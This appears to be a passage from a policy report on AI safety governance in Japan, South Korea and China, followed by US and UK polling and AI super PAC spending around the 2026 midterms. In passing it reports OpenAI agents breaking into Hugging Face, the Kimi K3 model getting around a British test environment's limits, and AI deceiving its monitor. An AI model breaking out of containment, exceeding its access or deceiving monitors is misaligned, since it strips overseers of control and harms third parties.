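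Japan's AI Act of 2025 dropped the duties for frontier developers. It created a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and required the government to write a basic plan for AI. Companies must cooperate with government measures, and ministries may investigate harmful cases and give advice, but the act contains no fines. It came fully into force on 1 September 2025.

The LDP and its partner Komeito had lost their majority in the lower house in October 2024, so they needed opposition votes. The Constitutional Democratic Party, then the largest opposition party, voted for the bill, and the Communist Party voted against it. The lower house committee added a non-binding resolution that called for action against sexual deepfakes, among other things. The Constitutional Democrats' vote is good evidence that they accepted a law without penalties. The bill did not address loss of control, so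 the vote does not show what they thought about it.

In December 2025 the cabinet of Sanae Takaichi, who had become prime minister in October, adopted the first basic plan. According to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026), the plan's aims include faster adoption, a stronger domestic industry and a stronger institute that carries out technical evaluations. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reported that the government also planned to double the institute's staff. With 60 people, the institute would still have less than a third of the staff of its British counterpart.

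Six months later, Takaichi's government was revising the plan. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, the draft promised closer work with foreign agencies and developers and, with Anthropic's Mythos model in mind, stressed cyber-attacks that exploit AI. There was already evidence of such attacks.

### South Korea's institute and the AI Basic Act

South Korea opened its AI safety institute on 27 November 2024, under President Yoon Suk Yeol of the People Power Party. The institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory. On opening day its director, Kim Myung-joo, said the institute was not a regulatory agency and promised that safety rules would not become obstacles for companies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*. The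 newspaper also reported a staff shortage.

Six days later Yoon declared martial law. The National Assembly impeached him on 14 December and passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December. The act merged 19 bills, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and gave the institute a legal basis.

Of the 264 members present, 260 voted for the act, one voted against it and three abstained. The Democratic Party held 170 of the 300 seats and the People Power Party 108, so even if every other member voted in favour, at least 68 People Power Party members must have done so too. Few laws on AI have had such broad support, though members were also voting on industrial policy, labels for AI-generated content and much else besides frontier models.

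The act and its enforcement decree regulate frontier models mainly by size. If a developer used at least 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and the model meets further tests of how advanced and how consequential it is, the developer must:

1. identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life;
2. set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents;
3. send the results to the science ministry.

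The threshold is the same as in the American state laws and ten times the EU's. Foreign companies must also comply. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, advises American firms to check their compliance before they launch a product in Korea. But when the act took effect on 22 January 2026, officials said that no model in the world yet met all the criteria for regulation under its strictest chapter.

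The penalties are also small. The highest fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government is allowing a one-year grace period before it collects any (Chung, 2026, *APAA e-Newsletter*). The grace period matters to a small Korean firm that has to label its chatbot's output. A frontier developer would hardly notice the fine even without the grace period, and would probably comply mainly to stay on good terms with the government.

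| | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Institute | Japan AI Safety Institute, since February 2024 | Korea AI Safety Institute, since November 2024 |
| Law | AI Act, fully in force since September 2025 | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 |
| Duties for the largest models | Only a general duty to cooperate with the government | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, report to the ministry |
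| Highest fine | None | 30 million won, after a grace period of a year |
| Can the institute stop a release? | No | No |

### What the Democratic Party changed

Lee Jae-myung of the Democratic Party won the presidential election of June 2025 after the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office. His party had voted for the act, which had not yet taken effect when he won. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* judged the 2025 preparations insufficient, so the grace period also gave the ministry time to catch up.

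The new government focused on growth. In December 2025 the Assembly passed the first amendment to the act, which reorganised the presidential committee on AI, according to MLex's *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved*. The National AI Committee is now called the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy. Article 12 is still headed "AI Safety Institute" in the official English text from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026). Lee's government therefore kept the institute's name even though it renamed another body that the act had created.

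The institute's funding increased. Kim expected a sharp rise for 2026, according to *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025). But spending on AI itself grew far faster. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports figures that Lee Ju-hee, a Democratic Party lawmaker, obtained from the science ministry. The ministry's draft budget for 2027 allocates 27.4 billion won to AI safety and trust, 36% more than in 2026, and 6.149 trillion won to models, computing power and data, 116% more. Spending on models, computing power and data was 36 times spending on safety and trust in 2024 and would be 224 times as much in 2027.

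This ratio overstates the neglect, because testing a model costs much less than buying the chips to train one. A single project to buy servers accounts for 3.85 trillion won. But the safety figure also covers deepfakes and ethics, so only part of it pays for work on frontier models. The criticism is notable because it came from a member of the governing party.

The language changed too, though not only because of Lee. In October 2025 Kim told Yoo that safety institutes around the world were shifting their focus from theoretical threats to security risks such as malicious use. When the international network dropped "safety" from its name that December, he attributed the change to rapid advances in AI, as Yoo (2025) reports in *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*. He accepted the network's new emphasis but did not change his own institute's name.

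### Bills from both parties

Assembly members proposed nine amendments to the AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. Support for regulation did not split strictly along party lines between the two main parties. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) describes most of the amendments.

Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party wrote the proposal that matters most for catastrophic risk. He and nine colleagues want the state to designate and manage high-risk models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. They argue that the act has only general rules for "high-impact" uses of AI and no proper system for dangerous models. Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party wants companies to set in advance what an AI agent may do, and to manage the risks of connecting it to other systems. Other Democrats proposed security checks for AI in public bodies, but also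 making training data easier to use and requiring fewer labels. Jeon Jong-deok of the small Progressive Party wants stricter rules for AI that assigns and manages work.

Kim Sung-won's bill would go further than anything the government has proposed, but only ten members have put their names to it.

### Loss of control since September 2026

Bae Kyung-hoon, South Korea's deputy prime minister and science minister, responded within four days to Dario Amodei's call for slower progress. On 16 September, in a piece whose title called for "speed responsibility" instead of speed control, he wrote that Korea could not risk slowing down. 안 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'"*, quotes his main argument, that slowing down means something different for a country in the lead than for one trying to catch up. He wanted to accelerate research and industry while fitting brakes that work.

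Bae is right about the difference, but Korean developers, like Mistral in France, would gain time to catch up if the leading developers alone slowed down. Bae also did not say what the brakes were or who would be allowed to use them.

The presidential council took the same position at a seminar on 1 October. Its vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, accepted that the dangers had grown but said Korea needed safe frontier AI of its own to become one of the world's top three AI powers, according to 박 (2026), in *국가AI전략위 “AI 속도조절 없다”…역량 키우며 검증·통제 강화 제안*. Kim Sung-hoon, who runs the Korean developer Upstage, went further, arguing that Korea should first acquire AI that can improve itself and only then consider slowing down, according to 서 (2026), in *하정우 부위원장 "안전한 프론티어 AI 역량 확보는 선택 아닌 필수"*. This would delay the safeguards until Korea had already built the kind of system that most needs them. At the same seminar,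 Choi Dae-seon, a professor at Soongsil University, warned that the act's categories, which are based on high-impact uses and computing power, do not adequately cover the risks of frontier models.

Kim Myung-joo warned in an interview published on 19 November that AI agents can harm people who never used them (김, 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*). He wants a person to approve actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting important files or spending money, and a second AI to monitor what agents do. He also wants developers to keep logs so that investigators can find out why an agent acted as it did. These measures would help with ordinary accidents and the early stages of a loss of control, but they would help less against a system able to deceive the AI monitoring it.

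Kim said the institute has tested models from the government's programme for Korean-made AI, and examined systems for the internet company Kakao and the Assembly before they were used. It plans a portal where the public can report harm, possibly early in 2027. It does not approve or stop releases, and it has no guaranteed access to new models. Companies do not invite the institute in just because it wants to test something, Kim said, so Korea has to secure access through diplomacy and law. Britain discovered the same weakness in September, but unlike Britain, Korea already has a law to which it could add a right of access.

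Japan's clearest statement came from Prime Minister Takaichi, who told a meeting hosted by France on 9 November that advanced AI was creating new security challenges, including cyber-attacks and loss of control, and that countries had to deal with them together. She announced no new duty for developers. Jiji Press's *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026) also reports that Japan hopes to host an AI summit soon.

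She also did not sign the meeting's declaration, as Ziegler (2026) notes in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*. The signatories promised strict compliance with safety standards, with oversight by national authorities and independent evaluation. That would fit badly with Japan's law, which has no penalties, and this may be why she did not sign. But her decision should not be given much weight, because only six governments signed on the first day and the list remained open, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Neither South Korea nor Britain was among the six, although Britain's government would soon call loss of control an urgent danger.

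### Whether agreement explains the stable names

The institutes' names may have stayed the same because the main parties agreed about the institutes, so a new government had no reason to interfere. South Korea fits this explanation fairly well. Both large parties voted for the act, and when the Democrats took over they kept the institute, its name and its director. They had enough seats to remove the word "safety" when they amended the act in December 2025, but did not.

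An institute's legal basis may matter more than cross-party support in determining whether it keeps its name. The American commerce secretary could rename his institute by announcement, even though members of both parties supported the institute, whereas a South Korean minister would need the National Assembly to amend Article 12. Japan complicates this explanation because its government created its institute without a dedicated law, yet the institute has kept its name.

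But Japan is a poor test of agreement between parties, because the LDP has led the government throughout the institute's existence and no rival party has had the chance to rename it. Japan does show that an institute's mandate can change without a change of ruling party. The institute began by writing guides, and since December 2025 the LDP has wanted it to evaluate models, with twice the staff.

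The Korean institute's mandate has also changed, moving towards security, AI agents and complaints from the public, but its name has not. Agreement between the parties therefore explains the institutes' names better than their work. The parties had also agreed to a modest arrangement, in which the institute could not block a product and the largest fine was about $20,000. If the Assembly took up Kim Sung-won's bill, or gave the institute the access to models that its director wants, the parties would have to decide whether they still agree when safety measures burden companies.

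## China: a ruling party without an opposition

The Chinese Communist Party has governed China since 1949 and faces no electoral rival. Eight smaller parties have seats in the legislature, but they accept its leadership. Because no opposition questions its ministers about how they would handle a dangerous model and no election forces it to publish a programme, outsiders have to work out its position on frontier AI from official documents. The warnings in these documents became much stronger between July 2024 and November 2026.

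### How to rank the party's documents

Laws and recorded votes reveal less in China than in a democracy, because the legislature almost never rejects what party leaders propose. It helps more to know who issued a document:

1. **A Central Committee decision.** The committee has about 200 full members, and its decisions guide the whole party for years.
2. **A Politburo study session.** The party's two dozen top leaders hear from an expert, and then Xi Jinping, the general secretary, speaks. His remarks are not law, but officials treat them as instructions.
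3. **An article in *Qiushi*.** The Central Committee's theory journal explains the party's thinking to officials. An article signed by Xi carries his authority, while other essays mainly show what the editors consider acceptable to print.
4. **A ministry's plan.** Ministries have to follow everything above, but their plans are the most likely to contain tasks and deadlines.

A leader's statement matters more in China than in Britain or the United States, because no colleague will openly contradict it. But the highest-level documents are often the vaguest, so a company may learn more about its duties from a ministry than from the Central Committee.

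### From a phrase in 2024 to a threat to human survival

In July 2024 the Central Committee's Third Plenum, which set the party's economic and social agenda for the next five years, adopted the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, note that the committee listed this goal alongside pandemics and cybersecurity but did not specify which AI risks it meant. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, which made the goal more ambiguous.

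The first explicit description of losing control of AI came from much lower in the hierarchy, in a September 2024 framework issued under the guidance of the internet regulator. It raised the possibility of future AI acquiring resources by itself, copying itself and competing with humans for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the regulator's 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control".

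Xi told a Politburo study session in April 2025, between those two versions, that AI brought risks China had never met before, and he asked for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. He did not describe AI escaping its operators' control. In July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, he said that AI should "always remain under human control". A 2021 ethics document from the science ministry had contained almost the same phrase, so ideas about frontier risk seem to have moved up the party's hierarchy as well as down it.

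The strongest warning appeared in *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026, in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* by 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, whereas the regulator's frameworks had treated loss of control as a future possibility. Qing Yuan added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival. The essay does not mention OpenAI's agents, which had broken into Hugging Face four months earlier.

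*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The post cautions that some Chinese readers take the term for "explosion" to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, and that the essay may express the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The second caution matters more, because the warning about human survival is clear under either translation and *Qiushi* cannot commit a ministry to anything.

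Most of the essay concerns other problems, such as deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and poor countries' lack of computing power. Qing Yuan wanted governments to draw red lines but leave industry reasonable room to experiment. The essay does not call for a slowdown, a pause or a ban. It proposes that countries start with less sensitive joint work on climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, which might build trust but would not make frontier models safer.

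### Growth, self-reliance and a promised law

At the April 2025 session Xi also called for self-reliance in AI and told officials to focus on practical uses. That August the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target for use of AI agents and new-generation smart devices to reach more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It has published no comparable target for testing models for catastrophic risk.

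US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese firms were ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips they could still buy under licence, because China was building its own chip industry. He thought that industry was probably many years behind. If he is right, party leaders are accepting weaker chips now to become self-reliant later. They have shown no similar willingness to slow AI development for safety. The state-run *Global Times* attacked Anthropic's call to slow AI as a "Cold War" tactic.

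China's AI regulations are binding, but Singer and colleagues explain that the safety assessments required by its 2023 rules on generative AI mainly serve to keep politically sensitive material out of models' answers. A model could pass such an assessment and still help someone make a weapon.

Guidelines from May 2026 come closer to addressing frontier risk. They require developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, interrupting and recovering from improper behaviour, and they list "operational loss of control" among the dangers. On 3 November the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Standards this broad could cover training and companies' internal use of their models, which the EU's AI Act largely leaves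 out. But legislation may be slow to arrive, since the State Council put a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 and then dropped it.

### An association in place of an institute

China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit. The international network of institutes had started work without China, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes the association as a way for China to take part in international discussions.

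The name joins the two aims that the party wants to pursue together. In English, safety comes first. The Chinese name translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which puts development first and describes the body more accurately, since it links existing organisations:

- Tsinghua University in Beijing, whose address and telephone number the association uses;
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which both do technical research;
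- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which evaluates models;
- the China Center for Information Industry Development, an industrial research body under the industry ministry.

The last of these has little track record in AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent industry.

Several of the experts involved have warned about extreme risks for years. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan chaired the advisory body behind the 2021 ethics document. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, is not listed on the association's website, but she wrote an article introducing the association to foreign readers.

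Unlike the British institute, the association ran no tests of its own when Singer and colleagues studied it in mid-2025. It mainly represented China abroad and advised the government. Some of its members test models, including for whether they help people with dangerous chemicals, but the quality of that work is not always clear. Its leaders credibly claim government support, though the exact relationship is uncertain. This arrangement spares the government from choosing one organisation as the national authority. It also means nobody in the association has a duty to tell a Chinese company that its model is too dangerous to release.

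Canada and France also built their institutes from existing bodies, so the structure alone does not show a lack of seriousness. The bigger difference is that Britain's expert testers have no legal powers, while China's regulator has them but has used them mostly to control content. A Chinese system for frontier safety would need to connect the regulator's powers with the association's expertise.

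### What Trump and Xi agreed, and who wrote it down

Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The results listed in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) include a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House's wording on AI, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), was nearly the same but called the technology "Super Intelligence". China's foreign ministry said it respected the term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

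The Associated Press saw no major breakthrough in the visit (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, carried by ABC News, 2026). An incident channel could still be valuable. If an AI agent in one country attacked a power grid in the other, officials would need a quick way to explain that nobody had ordered it. But on 26 September Trump told reporters he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI "because we're leading by a lot" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

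The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. This time their governments described the conversation differently.

| Subject | Chinese account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September | In writing | In writing |
| Keeping AI under human control, November | In writing, as a remark by Xi | Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation |
| "Joint guardrails", November | Not mentioned | Trump, speaking the next day |
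| Humans involved in military decisions, November | Not mentioned | Bessent, in a television interview |

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions AI in one sentence, in which Xi asks both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. The article does not report that Trump agreed. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders' approaches.

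Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that AI should not act alone in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work. It is also unclear what counts as a major action, or whether approving a machine-generated list of targets would be enough human involvement.

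The missing text matters because the two countries have written such things down before. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House recorded this in its official account. Bessent may have described the Shenzhen conversation correctly, but until Beijing confirms his account, it is safer to treat it as the American version. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

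### Sincere concern or diplomacy

One reading is that the party, or an influential part of it, really fears losing control of AI. The internet regulator described the danger two years before the *Qiushi* essay, in a framework meant to guide Chinese developers. *Qiushi* is written mainly for party officials, so it would be an odd place for a message aimed only at foreigners. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many similar statements. In one, Zeng Yi, another scientist behind the association, told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. MIRI campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence development and was looking for encouraging signs, so its collection shows that such views exist in China but not how common they are.

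On the other reading, talk of catastrophe serves China's foreign policy. The essay came out three days before Xi met Trump. Qing Yuan complained about export controls and exclusive clubs of countries, and argued that no country can manage the danger alone, which is also a reason to give China a say in the rules. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions.

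The two readings can both be true, since a government can fear a danger and also use it to bargain. The journal's website, 求是网, reprinted the warning unchanged on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so the editors did not drop the subject after the summit. This is only slight evidence of sincerity, because reprinting a paragraph takes almost no effort.

Decisions that required China to give something up would be better evidence of whether its warnings are sincere. The promised law could require Chinese developers to test models for weapons risks and loss of control before release, and the regulator could then hold back a leading model that failed. The regulator could also stop a company from publishing a dangerous model's weights, even though open models win Chinese firms users around the world. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the limits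 of a British test environment. If something similar happened inside a Chinese laboratory and Beijing told Washington through the incident channel, it would be hard to argue that the warnings were just diplomacy. If the warnings instead faded as soon as the United States relaxed its chip controls, they would look much less sincere.

Concern about frontier AI risk seems real among China's scientific advisers and some of its regulators. There is less evidence that it has changed the priorities of the leaders above them, who have not yet publicly given up any economic growth for frontier safety.

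## What voters and donors want, and whether parties follow

Most voters in Britain and the United States want governments to be more careful with AI, and supporters of rival parties disagree about this less than their leaders do. But few of them choose a candidate for that reason, so a party can often ignore them without losing many votes. Donors care more, and in 2026 they spent tens of millions of dollars on American elections, some to prevent strict AI rules and some to get them.

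### Left and right in Britain

The most careful British evidence comes from Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) in the British Social Attitudes series (*BSA 42*). They compared the most left-wing third of a national panel with the most right-wing third, about 1,080 people in each. They asked about eight uses of AI, from reading cancer scans to deciding who qualifies for welfare. For each use, they subtracted each person's concern from the benefit they saw, giving a net score between −3 and +3.

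People on the right were more favourable to nearly every use of AI. The gap was widest for welfare decisions, where the average was −0.6 on the left and +0.2 on the right. There was almost no gap for large language models, which averaged +0.3 on the left and +0.4 on the right. The left worried more about jobs. For language models, 48% of the left and 37% of the right named job losses as a concern.

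The left and right disagreed much less about regulation. The survey asked, "What would make you more comfortable with AI technologies being used?" and let people choose several answers. Laws that ban some uses and guide the rest were chosen by 76% of people on the left and 70% on the right. Among the whole public the figure was 72%, up from 62% in 2023. The small gap between left and right remained statistically significant after Sippy and colleagues allowed for ethnicity, digital skills, income, age and education, so their description of support as "equally high" on both sides is slightly too strong. Income and digital skills seemed to matter more than politics.

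The survey provides little evidence of whether voters would back a ban on superintelligence, because people can feel more comfortable with a law without demanding one, and none of the eight uses involves a catastrophic risk.

The survey also cannot show that ideology causes these attitudes. Other things being equal, respondents one point further right on the political scale had net scores 0.32 higher for welfare decisions and 0.08 higher for cancer scans. But the researchers measured politics and attitudes at the same time, and something they did not measure, such as the news people read, could influence both. To test for cause, a researcher could tell a random half of the respondents what their party wants before asking for their own view.

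Sippy and colleagues summarise earlier American studies, by Castelo and Ward in 2021 and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues in 2023, which found that conservatives tended to see AI as risky but opposed regulating it. If so, a Republican politician can share these voters' fears about AI and still expect them to dislike a new regulator.

More in Common's *Britons' attitudes towards technology* reports that most Britons think technological change is too fast, and that Conservative and Reform UK voters are especially likely to think so. Reform's supporters also trust institutions less than other voters do to introduce new technology. So people on the right may like particular uses of AI and still dislike the pace of change. Labour voters are more trusting, and they are also the heaviest users of AI assistants, according to a June 2026 poll in City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains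 split on impact*.

These differences do not match the parties' policies well. Conservative and Reform voters are the most uneasy about the speed of "technological change", but the Conservative front bench opposed a moratorium on superintelligence in January 2026, and Reform has no known position on loss of control. "Technological change" is a much wider subject than frontier AI, however, and some respondents may have been thinking of technologies such as self-service tills.

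### American voters after the September warnings

American pollsters asked more directly about frontier AI in the weeks after Dario Amodei's essay and Donald Trump's reply. Three polls give results by party. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation. *Trump and AI* (2026) reports a poll of likely voters recruited from online panels. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll by YouGov.

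| Answer | Dates and sample, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | 76% | 54% |
| Prioritise safety over innovation | 15–16 September, 1,007 likely voters | 80% | 73% |
| The risks of AI are very serious | 18–21 September | 53% | 29% |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 15–16 September, 1,007 likely voters | 4% | 40% |

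Republicans are less alarmed than Democrats, but most of them do not share Trump's view of the pace of AI development. *Trump and AI* found that 77% of Republicans approved of his work as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy. Another 42% were unsure about the policy, so many Republicans had not adopted his view but still might.

The parties' voters look even more alike on extinction risk. Hashim and colleagues, who argue that Trump's position is bad politics, cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". The same share of Trump's and Kamala Harris's 2024 voters, 17%, chose the most extreme answer, that this was almost certain.

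They also cite a poll in which 60% wanted to slow AI down to make it safe "even if that means China gets ahead of us". This is the most awkward result for Trump, because competition with China is his main argument. But the question was hypothetical, and some of the 60% might change their minds if China took the lead.

Voters may have different fears from the researchers who want a slowdown. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September, found that 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves. A politician who talks only about hackers and terrorists is therefore addressing the more common fear.

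### How the wording moves the result

Depending on the poll, the share of Americans who appear to fear extinction from AI ranges from about a quarter to about three quarters. In Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 27% of 3,008 registered voters called extinction likely. In the Politico poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, and 73% told Quinnipiac University Poll that they were very or somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival. Jain's poll dates from late May and early June, so the September warnings may explain part of the gap. But the answers are also compatible, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could reasonably call it unlikely, consider the risk moderate and be very concerned.

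Answers to poll questions about the speed of AI development depend on which option is presented with a downside. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters chose a careful approach to manage risks over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). The 60% who would slow down in September 2026 had to accept that China might get ahead. Support was lower when slowing down meant accepting that risk, as one would expect, but the polls also had different samples and dates, so the difference is not an exact measure of the effect of wording.

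A Quinnipiac University poll shows the same problem within a single survey. Asked whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, 86% of respondents said yes. Given four choices about pace, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% chose a slowdown. A campaigner who cites the 86% as support for a pause is therefore counting people who want something milder.

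The pollster's interests also matter. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for safeguards, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Few people would refuse an off switch that required no sacrifice, so this figure doesn't show what voters would give up to have one.

Pollsters even disagree about which party voters trust on AI:

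- In April, 51% of registered voters said Democrats would handle it better and 46% said Republicans, according to Fox News (2026).
- In September, Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll.
- Later that month AP-NORC found 23% for the Democrats, 21% for the Republicans and 39% who trusted neither.

The last result is probably the most informative, because it shows how many people the other two questions may have pushed into choosing a side.

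### Holding a view and voting on it

David Shor, a Democratic pollster, found in September 2026 that AI ranked 22nd among voters' most important issues, roughly level with crime. In June, Jain found that only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI would probably cause human extinction but did not put it in their top two.

Voters have sensible reasons to give the risk of an AI catastrophe little weight when they vote. They may expect it to come much later than their next electricity bill. An issue can also affect a vote only if the voter thinks one candidate would handle it better, so AI gave the 39% who trusted neither party on it little reason to prefer either.

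Polls from the November midterms seem to conflict on how much AI mattered to voters. The Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But in an NBC exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor (Gage, 2026, *The AI factions*).

Cygnal seems to have asked voters for their main reason, whereas NBC let them rate AI without choosing between it and other issues. A person can call ten issues major and still vote on the cost of living. NBC also combined AI with data centres, which people can see and hear from their homes. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) described the majority as people for whom data centres were a top issue, and left out AI. Neither result shows how many people voted because of catastrophic risk, though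 the number is probably very small.

Parties still have reason to take AI seriously despite its low place in Shor's ranking. Crime ranked about as low, yet American parties campaign on it constantly. An issue can matter in a close race if it sways even a few voters or supports a larger complaint. In the discussion Mills reports, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters were angry less about any one use of AI than about a world that felt out of their control.

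### The campaign funds

Much of the AI industry's election money goes through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. Gage puts their AI-related spending at $72.3 million by 6 November, with $44.4 million from groups that wanted stricter rules and $27.9 million from their opponents. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker's figure of $79 million across 68 seats in Congress.

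| Fund or network | What it wants | Main donors | General elections, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation and one national law that overrides the states | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Lost most of its competitive races; won in safe seats |
| Public First | Binding rules for frontier companies | Anthropic, $40 million to its non-profit arm | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
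| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | To make money from the AI industry a liability for candidates | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Everyone they opposed lost |

Andreessen and Horowitz run a large venture capital firm, and Greg Brockman is the president of OpenAI. Brockman and Anthropic paid for opposing campaigns, so the AI industry's political money does not all support one side. Leading the Future and Public First each have one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans, which lets them reward allies in either party.

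Leading the Future and Public First had their most expensive fight in a Democratic primary in June for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write New York's law on frontier AI, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat did not give Leading the Future a nominee who opposed regulation.

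In the general election, Leading the Future spent more to support Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, than any other candidate in a competitive race. Stan puts the spending at $4.8 million, though Gage found $3.2 million in official records. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The network also backed Republicans who lost House races in Montana and North Carolina. A few days before the vote, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties.

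### Wins and losses in a Democratic year

A fund's success rate shows little about its influence, because the fund can choose candidates who were going to win anyway. The cryptocurrency industry's main fund, for example, reported a success rate of about 92%. It had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

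The AI funds' results are weak evidence of what voters want on AI, because many of their losses came in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage names 13 general-election candidates whom Leading the Future or Public First supported in their most notable races. All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, whichever network supported them. If voters had rewarded candidates for wanting strict AI rules, Public First's Republicans should have done better. In one Florida district the two networks supported opposing candidates, and Leading the Future's Democrat beat Public First's Republican.

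The perfect record of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together is no more convincing. Their 11 victories count the defeat of Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, because both groups opposed him. Nine of their ten targets were Republicans, whose defeats the national swing could explain. It cannot explain the defeat of the tenth, Democrat Jimmy Gomez of California, but one race is too few to prove much.

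Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored members of Congress on their AI records and found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose had favoured faster adoption. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many Republicans in equally close seats had the same record and survived. Newsweek's more useful finding is that the parties' average scores were close on safety and regulation, and far apart only on data centres.

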